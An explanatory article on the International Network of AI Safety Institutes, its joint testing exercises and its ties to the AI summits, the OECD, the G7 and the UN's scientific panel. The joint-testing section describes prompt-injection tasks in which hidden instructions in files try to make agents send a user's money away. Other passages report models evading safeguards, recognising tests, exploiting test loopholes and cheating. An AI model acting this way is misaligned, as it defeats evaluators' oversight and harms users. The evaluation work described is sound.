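# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes and its relations with the AI summits, the OECD, the G7 and the United Nations

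## How the AI summits created the Network, 2023–2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. Its ten members are AI safety institutes, or government offices with a similar mandate, from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Network launched in San Francisco in November 2024, and since December 2025 its official name has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The members' main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation might test whether a model can help someone plan a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them.

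Governments that run such tests have a practical reason to compare methods. A model's score depends partly on the settings used to produce its answers, the rules for marking them and how hard testers try to draw out what it can do. In a 2024 pilot test, the American, British and Singaporean institutes found that small differences in method could shift the results, according to a fact sheet on the launch from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024). When two governments get different results for the same model, the cause may therefore be a difference between their tests. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, until 2025 the AI Safety Institute), names comparability as a main aim of the Network's work. AI companies may also give only a few institutes access to unreleased models.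 *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) points out that the others can stay informed only if those few share what they learn.

The Network is one of several international efforts on AI. Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), with Geneva to follow in June 2027. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also began at Bletchley. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, works on AI policy and since July 2024 has housed the older, intergovernmental Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and the OECD runs the framework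 through which companies report on it. At the United Nations, the General Assembly has created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

### Bletchley: a wide declaration and a narrow session

The UK convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, India and Kenya, and the EU endorsed its main text, the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, they warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". The phrase refers to research in general and does not mention government institutes.

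On the second day at Bletchley, leaders from ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, to discuss testing. The countries did not include China or India. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that the governments agreed they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models, and that they would work with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". They planned to second staff to one another, develop common testing methods and share results where it was safe. The group had thus narrowed from 29 parties to 11 within a day of the promise of inclusiveness, and the same 11 signed the Network's founding text at Seoul six months later.

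The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the same session. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to a "Foundation Model Taskforce" that the British government announced in April 2023, and puts its funding at about £100 million until 2030. The US announced its own institute the same month, with $10 million and around a dozen staff, and Japan followed in February 2024. The paper groups these three as a "first wave" of technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. By autumn 2024, four more jurisdictions had comparable bodies. Singapore gave the job to its existing Digital Trust Centre, Canada and France set up new bodies, and the EU had its AI Office, which also regulates the European AI market. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysis, people were already calling this spread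 the "Bletchley effect".

### Seoul: a statement of intent

South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. Leaders of the ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and its annex on the first day, and a wider group of ministers agreed to a separate statement on the second, according to the Australian government's *Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the Declaration, the leaders backed efforts to create or expand safety institutes, endorsed the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (text published by the Prime Minister of Canada) and welcomed the UN's talks on a Global Digital Compact (copy from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). The G7 and the UN were therefore already working on AI when the institutes began to cooperate.

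The annex is the Network's founding text. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the signatories declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They meant to make their technical methods compatible, and they listed steps this might involve:

- sharing information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks
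- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and data sets, or building them together
- setting up shared technical resources and promoting international standards.

None of this is binding. The steps "may include" these things, several of them only "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No signatory promised to create an institute, spend money, share a particular test result or join by a given date, and the text has no rules on membership or decision-making. The UK government's press release that day overstated the wording when it announced that the agreement had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", though this was a fair account of the political intent.

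Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the Network during the summit. In September 2024 she and Secretary of State Antony Blinken invited its members to a meeting in San Francisco. In NIST's announcement that month, she described the meeting as part of "close, thoughtful coordination with our allies and like-minded partners".

### San Francisco: four areas of work and three tracks

The members met on 20–21 November 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute as the Network's first chair. Technical experts held a working session, joined by AI developers, academics and civil society groups. The members adopted a mission statement, dated 21 November, that covers research, testing, guidance and inclusion (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). For research, they plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with the wider scientific community. For testing, they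 plan to build common best practices, possibly through joint exercises and by exchanging results from domestic evaluations, though only "as appropriate". For guidance, they plan to develop shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret tests. For inclusion, they plan to give countries at every level of development access to information and technical tools.

The meeting itself had three narrower tracks. The first was synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio or video. Child sexual abuse material and fraud were among the main concerns. The members published a research agenda on how to trace such content and stop models from producing harmful material. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million towards it. The pledges on NIST's list add up to about that sum when counting only one year of South Korea's four-year, $7.2 million programme. The largest pledge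 for the year, $3.8 million, came from the US aid agency USAID.

The second track was the testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many products run. The pilot test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B contributed to this work. On the third track, risk assessment, the members agreed that an assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria do not define how much risk is too much. Adan and colleagues advised the Network not to address that question because it is more a matter of values than of measurement.

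The Network has no founding treaty, regulatory power or secretariat of its own. In late 2024 the British and American institutes, with help from other US agencies, organised its meetings and managed the flow of information. Adan and colleagues, who were among those proposing a secretariat, thought the Network "better conceptualized as a gathering of various different entities rather than itself an entity". Among the members, the EU's AI Office can regulate, but only under European law and for the European market. Most institutes depend on companies' goodwill. Wählisch (2026) observed in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that such an institute may find a dangerous capability and still be unable to make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay a release.

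### Who joined and who did not

The founding members were nearly, but not quite, the Seoul signatories.

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Bletchley testing session, 2023 | Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | Founding member, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, UK, US | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the EU |
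| Kenya | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| China, India | Yes | No | No | No |

Germany had no institute of its own in 2024, but that cannot fully explain its absence. Australia, Kenya and South Korea became founding members even though Araujo and colleagues did not count them among the seven jurisdictions that had an institute or something like one that autumn. The mission statement leaves room for them because it covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. Kenya is the only African member. Its presence fits the statement's emphasis on inclusion and on cultural and linguistic diversity, though the founding documents do not explain why it was chosen.

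China's absence follows a pattern that began at Bletchley, where the British hosts invited Chinese officials to some meetings and not to others. TIME's report from San Francisco called the absence notable amid growing US-China tension over AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, stressed in a recorded message to the meeting that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road". China also had no obvious counterpart to the members' institutes at the time. A "Chinese AI Safety Network" existed, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it. Rivalry explains the absence better than the lack of a counterpart does, because the members applied the institutional test loosely elsewhere.

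India sent representatives to the Seoul summit, according to a second Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysis, and Tech Policy Press reports that it supported the ministers' statement with 26 other countries and the EU. But it was not part of the leaders' group that signed the Statement of Intent. Accounts differ on whether India now has an institute. Wählisch lists it among the countries that do, while a Hindustan Times opinion piece published four weeks later, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), assumes it does not.

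On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an institute, DE-AISI, to pool the government's capacity for analysing advanced models and to exchange findings with institutes abroad, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). It began as a "virtual" institution with staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, and the government formally announced it on 31 August. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, read the decision as carrying out Germany's commitment at Seoul, and take joint statements with Britain and France as a sign that the institute is to join the international network. A Franco-German agreement already provides for it to work with INESIA, the French member body, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France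 deepen partnership on AI safety and security*.

Germany had not joined when AISI published the latest list of members on 23 July 2026. The list has the same ten members as in November 2024. It predates the formal announcement of the German institute, but there were no reports of a new member by early December.

### The argument over a small club

Just before the launch, Adan and colleagues set out the case for keeping the Network small, although they favoured a form of expansion. New members might bring less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, and a larger group might cooperate only on what every member could accept. Some evaluations involve classified information and suit only states that already share intelligence. A company may also hesitate to open its model to one institute if the results will be shared with many. A narrow technical remit would also keep the Network from overlapping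 with the work of the OECD, the G7 and the UN, where diplomats negotiate principles.

Critics objected that a few mostly rich countries were deciding what safe AI means for everyone. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, written after the 2026 summit, describes the Seoul signatories as "still largely Global North actors". It also criticizes global safety discussions for often dwelling on frontier risks and ignoring harms already common in the South, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The Hindustan Times piece warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. Adan and colleagues added the practical objection that cyberattacks cross borders, while countries with AI development close to the frontier, above all China but also the United Arab Emirates, were outside the Network.

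Adan and colleagues proposed tiered membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries just starting their safety work would be associates, which could join working groups and use some shared resources but not vote. Companies, universities and other governments could observe. China might enter as an associate, or individual Chinese research bodies as observers. Regional institutes could represent several countries, sparing each the cost of building its own. Adan and colleagues accepted that the harms a technical network would leave out were important, but thought other forums might be better places to address them.

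Secrecy is a weak argument for keeping the Network small, because the most sensitive work took place outside it. In the week of the launch, the American and British institutes released preliminary findings from their joint pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reported their conclusion that the model's safeguards could be "routinely circumvented". Adan and colleagues advised against moving pre-release access to models into the Network. If secrets stay in bilateral channels, they give little reason to exclude a country from work on testing methods, which the Network now publishes. Expertise and speed are better reasons, though Kenya's admission suggests that the founders were willing to compromise on expertise.

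Membership tiers would do less to address Research ICT Africa's complaint, which is partly about what the institutes test for, because a network of fifty members could still focus on frontier risks. AISI's July 2026 list includes only the ten original members and shows no tiers.

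## The Network and the summits since Paris, 2025–2026

The summits shifted their focus away from safety less than three months after the Network's launch. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the closing statement dealt mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count six references to AI safety in the statement, down from 15 in the Bletchley Declaration and 14 in the Seoul Declaration. Almost 60 states endorsed the statement, but the US and the UK did not.

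The two governments refused for different reasons. According to Singh and colleagues, the UK found the statement unclear on global governance and too weak on national security. US Vice President JD Vance wanted governments to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its risks, and warned that European regulation could hold back innovation. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) also quotes him on "hand-wringing about safety".

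Within days of the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to risks with security implications. In June 2025 the US reorganised its own institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is still part of NIST. These two institutes had organised the Network's work, and the Network now lacked a clear leader. Slides from Korea AISI, the South Korean member, describe the chairmanship as undecided from the Paris summit until July.

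### Vancouver and San Diego

The institutes' directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives from nine of the ten members, including the US but not Kenya. The members published a research agenda on AI-generated content and the results of their third joint test. MLex's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* reports that they agreed to continue their safety research despite diverging national approaches.

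The members settled the Network's leadership in early December at a meeting in San Diego, which CAISI hosted alongside the AI conference NeurIPS. The UK became "Network Coordinator" for 2026, and the Network took its present name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. That explanation is probably incomplete, since the British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

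### Three joint tests

In a joint testing exercise, several institutes run or mark the same tests to find out where their methods differ. The Network has published three such exercises.

| | Models | Subject | Languages | Leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14 in one of the tests | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards against five kinds of harm; cybersecurity | 10 in the language tests | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) |
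| July 2025 | Six unnamed models, two of them only as judges | Agents: fraud, data leaks, cybersecurity | 9 in the fraud and leak tests | Singapore (fraud, leaks), UK (cybersecurity) |

The pilot was a proof of concept. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes its focus as method rather than new findings about safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the second exercise. The safeguards of both models tested were somewhat weaker in languages other than English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

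The third exercise was the largest. It dealt with agents, AI systems that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks. For the tests on fraud and data leaks, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, used 156 tasks per language, mostly adapted from public test sets. The institutes translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. There were three kinds of task:

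- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails and it has not simply refused the user's request.
- The user's request is vague, or risky in a way the user has not noticed. One task is to post tweets from a file in which one tweet contains a password. The agent passes if it asks for clarification or finishes the task without doing harm.

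The tools were simulations, so no real money or data moved. Singapore ran the tasks on a larger closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight model (Model B). Two other models judged the agents' steps and final answers, and human annotators marked the same records.

Neither agent did well. Across the languages, Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B about 23%. Results in English were slightly better overall, but only because of Model A. Model B passed more tasks in French (35%) than in English (24%).

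Model B scored better in Farsi than in English on the data-leak tasks, but the Canadian testers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi rather than more careful. They expect that more capable models will be less safe in that language. The judges were also unreliable. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with humans about 23% of the time on average and the other about 28%. When they disagreed, the judges were usually too lenient, and in one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign.

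The institutes had trouble comparing results across languages. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that had to recognise it, so an agent could fail because of the translation. Annotators disagreed about what was harmful, for instance whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced a verdict on unclear cases that others marked as impossible to assess. Each model ran only once per language, and a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. The French testers added that an overall pass rate means little when passing can require a refusal in one task and full completion in another. Even the English baseline is inconsistent, with Model A's pass rate given as 60% in the French chapter and 57% in the Canadian chapter.

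For the cybersecurity tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 hacking exercises from two public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They began with the same settings and varied them one at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. Doubling the text an agent could process before the test cut it off led to almost no extra successes. One model did worse when testers increased the randomness of its output. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their statistical analysis but as Model F in their conclusions. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

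*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the members' roles in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking guides. National wealth does not fully explain this division, since Canada is in a similar position to Kenya, and the published reports may omit some work. Still, Kenya gained a say in what the Network tests, though the public record does not show that it gained the means to run those tests itself.

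### From joint tests to guidance

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no further joint exercise by October 2026. The Network's main output that year was guidance.

On 13 February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Few specialists would object to them. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. Evaluators should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use. They should also check for faults, state how uncertain their results are and consider different languages and cultures.

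The members left harder questions open:

- Does a test need a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators with little money, time or staff do first?
- How much should they publish, if details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it?

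The question about risk models matters most for the Network's purpose. Its founders set out to study the risks of advanced AI, but some participants in San Diego pointed out that evaluations do not always measure risk. Several members later wrote posts on the other questions. According to AISI, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material such as data sets on chemical or biological weapons. The French institute advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

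The members completed their first guidance document in July 2026, when they met in Seoul alongside ICML. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. It covers automated tests, in which software (often another language model) marks the answers.

Under the guidance, evaluators comparing models should always mark the answers by the same criteria but need not always use the same prompts. If the aim is to measure the best each model can do, a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability.

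Evaluators who adjust prompts and settings in this way risk fitting them to the test questions, so they should tune on one set of questions and report results only from another. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with a handful more for first experiments. Evaluators should also keep full logs, compare a sample of the automated marks with human ones, and check for models that cheat, for example by searching for the answers online, and for signs that a model has recognised it is being tested.

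Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) does not cover, among other things, agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, or the interpretation of results. A government that wants to know whether a model makes cyberattacks easier would need several of these. The Network's members plan to work on agents next.

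### What London and Washington want from the Network

The British and American governments describe the Network in very different terms. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, says its mission is to "make trust the foundation of progress", and the British press release presents public trust as vital to the adoption of AI and the jobs that may follow. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI founded the Network, although CAISI's predecessor did so. It adds that CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British release uses the word "safety" only in the Network's old name, and the American release does not use it at all.

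Guidance on log files and test questions is compatible with both sets of aims. The aims would be harder to reconcile if the Network considered new members, because admitting China could be consistent with building trust in AI but hardly with countering authoritarian influence.

The US stayed involved in the Network after the Trump administration took office, although there is some evidence that its political support weakened. The chairmanship was unsettled for months, and the US, which had helped to lead the pilot, took no part in the third joint test. But American officials went to Vancouver, CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST's draft guidelines were the most important basis for the July 2026 guidance. The US government has also claimed that it founded the Network, which it would have little reason to do if it had abandoned it.

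The other explanation, that technical work protected the Network, fits better. A government can agree on how to run a test without committing to a view of how dangerous AI is or how to regulate it. The MLex report also suggests that members deliberately kept to research when their politics diverged. This protection may have had a drawback, because the Network has published less about how actual models behave since July 2025, though politics may not be the reason. NAAIMES says starting with automated tests is practical because new evaluators are likely to run them first.

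### New Delhi: "secure and trusted" AI

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. The Network planned a meeting there to compare lessons, try its approaches on real uses of AI and agree priorities for its next phase. The summit declaration does not mention the Network. The "International Network of AI for Science Institutions" it refers to is a separate platform for sharing research capacity.

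The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration either. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). Safety was still a subject at the summit, where Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained that participants had talked in the corridors about risks from child safety to loss of control but left them out of the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

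Counts of the endorsers differ because the list grew. Nolan reported 88 countries and international organisations on 23 February. Brookings put the total at 92 by 12 March, which matches the Indian ministry's list of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The list includes China, Russia, the UK and the US. The US signed although Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the summit that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding, as everything in the declaration is.

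During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance that aims to secure semiconductor supply chains and counter China's AI efforts. Japan, South Korea and the UK, all members of the Network, already belonged to it.

Two other initiatives from New Delhi come closer to the Network's own work. The declaration's endorsers recognised the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform that is to collect technical tools, benchmarks and best practices for anyone to use and adapt. Singh and colleagues report that the summit's working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for much the same purpose. The Trusted AI Commons could spread the Network's guidance to countries without an institute, but it could also become a rival source of advice on how to test AI.

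On 20 February, research and civil society organisations launched a separate network for the Global South. Its name was "Global South AI Safety Research Network" in the session title, but the organisers called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Urvashi Aneja, who heads Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries in the South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that local organisations can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

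At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of such a risk. A pregnant woman whose waters have broken needs urgent care, but the phrase for this in some local languages translates literally as "thrown away water", and an AI system might miss the emergency. The new network plans to build multilingual benchmarks, classify gender-related harms, and study public procurement, evaluation methods and health systems.

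Its projects overlap with the Network's work on languages, but it has no government members and puts more weight on harm in everyday use. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called it "timely but also late", because the South had played so little part in international work on safety. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that too many networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate.

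### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. Singh and colleagues see little appetite for a global watchdog, especially among the leading AI powers. They suggest that Switzerland could instead open discussions on a scientific institution that would audit AI models for the whole world, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Developing countries and start-ups could then use evaluation tools they cannot afford to build. Such an institution would go well beyond the Network, which publishes methods but has no laboratory. AISI's July 2026 plans for the Network include more guidance, particularly on agents, but no role at the Geneva summit.

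## The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel, 2023–2026

The Network's members work on how to test AI. They do not review the wider research on what AI can do and what risks it poses. Two other groups of experts do that for governments. One group writes the International AI Safety Report (the Report). The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which published its first findings in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

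### How the Report works

The UK announced the Report on the second day of the Bletchley summit and commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), he and his team were to summarise existing research on frontier AI and identify priorities for further study, but not make policy recommendations. The UK wanted the Report to complement work by the UN, the OECD and GPAI.

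Governments advise on the text but do not control it. The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give Bengio the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Each participating government nominates a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Nominees cannot veto a near-final draft, but those who still disagree with it can ask for their views to be noted in a footnote or an appendix.

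*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes much the same procedures for the second edition as for the first. The writers had "full discretion" over the content under Bengio's leadership, and the nominees gave only technical feedback. The team had more than 30 members, mostly from universities and research organisations. About 30 civil society groups reviewed the draft, as did Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report covers.

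The British government is more closely involved in producing the report than any other government. Its AI Security Institute hosts the secretariat, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The secretariat advises Bengio on whom to appoint, collects the nominees' comments and helps make the text suitable for policymakers. For the 2026 edition, nine of its staff came from the institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research centre that Bengio founded.

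The UK government (2025) agreed with the other participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home". It expected talks at the UN and within the Network to inform the choice. A year later, the UK was still providing the secretariat.

The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) gives the dates of the first two publications. The full series so far is:

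- an interim version in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit
- the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit
- two interim updates over the following year, prompted by rapid advances in AI
- the second full edition in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

### Who backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. These nominators include China and India, which are outside the Network, and nine of the Network's ten members, all but the United States.

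The US had taken part before. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still listed a US Commerce Department lawyer among the nominees. The US is the only country on that list missing from the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision, so it is unclear whether the US objected to the content or was pulling back from international projects, as it had with the Paris climate agreement.

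Backing the Report commits a government to very little. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. Despite the American withdrawal, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the Report.

### Reviewing evidence and comparing tests

The Report relies on the kind of tests that the Network's members are trying to improve, but it does not take the results at face value. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable pre-release testing became harder in 2025 because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go unnoticed until after a model's release.

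Tests can also be inconclusive. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The Report describes such problems but leaves the response to others, including the Network's members, who work on part of it. Their July 2026 guidance, for example, advises evaluators to look for signs that a model has recognised a test. The Network can therefore make the evidence in future editions more reliable, but assessing the evidence as a whole remains the Report's task.

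### How the UN created its own panel

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue between governments. UN member states adopted both proposals in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly established the panel and the dialogue by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel.

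The UN Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any nationality. Each year it must review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it can also publish briefs on single topics. Like the Report, it makes no policy recommendations. Its scope is much wider than the Report's, though the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI.

The panel's speed was a concern from the start. While diplomats were negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) pointed out that most independent scientific panels work in fields where the science moves slowly. The draft resolution asked the AI panel for "timely and adaptive outputs".

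More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Panel, and Guterres recommended 40 of them. When the General Assembly met to appoint them on 12 February 2026, the US asked for a recorded vote. AP (2026) reported that the vote was 117 to 2, with only the US and Paraguay against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. The US objected that the UN Panel overreached the UN's mandate, an objection that UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* also notes. Yet the US had let the Assembly create the UN Panel by consensus less than six months earlier, and two of the 40 members are American.

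The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs on 3 March. At least four other people listed in the UN's *Panel Members* have worked on the Report. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University helped write the 2025 edition. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers for the 2026 edition, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel in 2025. The UN's nominee that year was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

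### The first findings

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. A comprehensive report is to follow in 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the data those companies choose to share. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel suggests national and regional AI safety institutes as one way to build that expertise. It also wants tests to fit local conditions. In East Africa, for example, safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch a scam that uses mobile money and a local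 language.

The members were less impressed with the existing forums where AI companies, governments and scientists can talk. They list the "AI Safety Institutes Network", which had taken a new name seven months earlier, alongside the AI summits, the OECD's partnership with GPAI and several industry and standards bodies. They call each one "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and describe a UN platform, open to every country, as a promising addition.

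"Partial" fairly describes a network with ten members, but "ad hoc" is harsher, since the Network has a coordinator, regular meetings and a plan of work. The passage also comes close to recommending a policy that would give the UN a larger role, although the UN Panel is supposed to avoid recommending policies.

### The first Global Dialogue

The findings went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dialogue as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The sessions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between countries with and without AI, safety, and human rights and oversight. The Dialogue has no power to regulate.

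In consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group whose top priority was help with building their own AI capacity. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments may therefore value the Network more for any help it can give them to run tests themselves than for its research on frontier models.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise an expert discussion held on 23 July under rules of anonymity. Several participants saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would come next. The Global Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the UN Panel's lasts three years.

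### Does the world need both reports?

The Report's 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, partly so that the Report would complement the UN Panel's work.

Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN Panel's preliminary report covers the emerging risks of AI systems that deceive people, recognise when they are being tested or escape human control. It cites the 2026 Report for several points, including the "evidence dilemma", which is prominent in both. The dilemma is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

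The UN Panel says more about subjects that the Report treats briefly or leaves out, such as children's rights, agriculture and language. It cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry in the region may find that example more useful than further results from laboratory tests of models.

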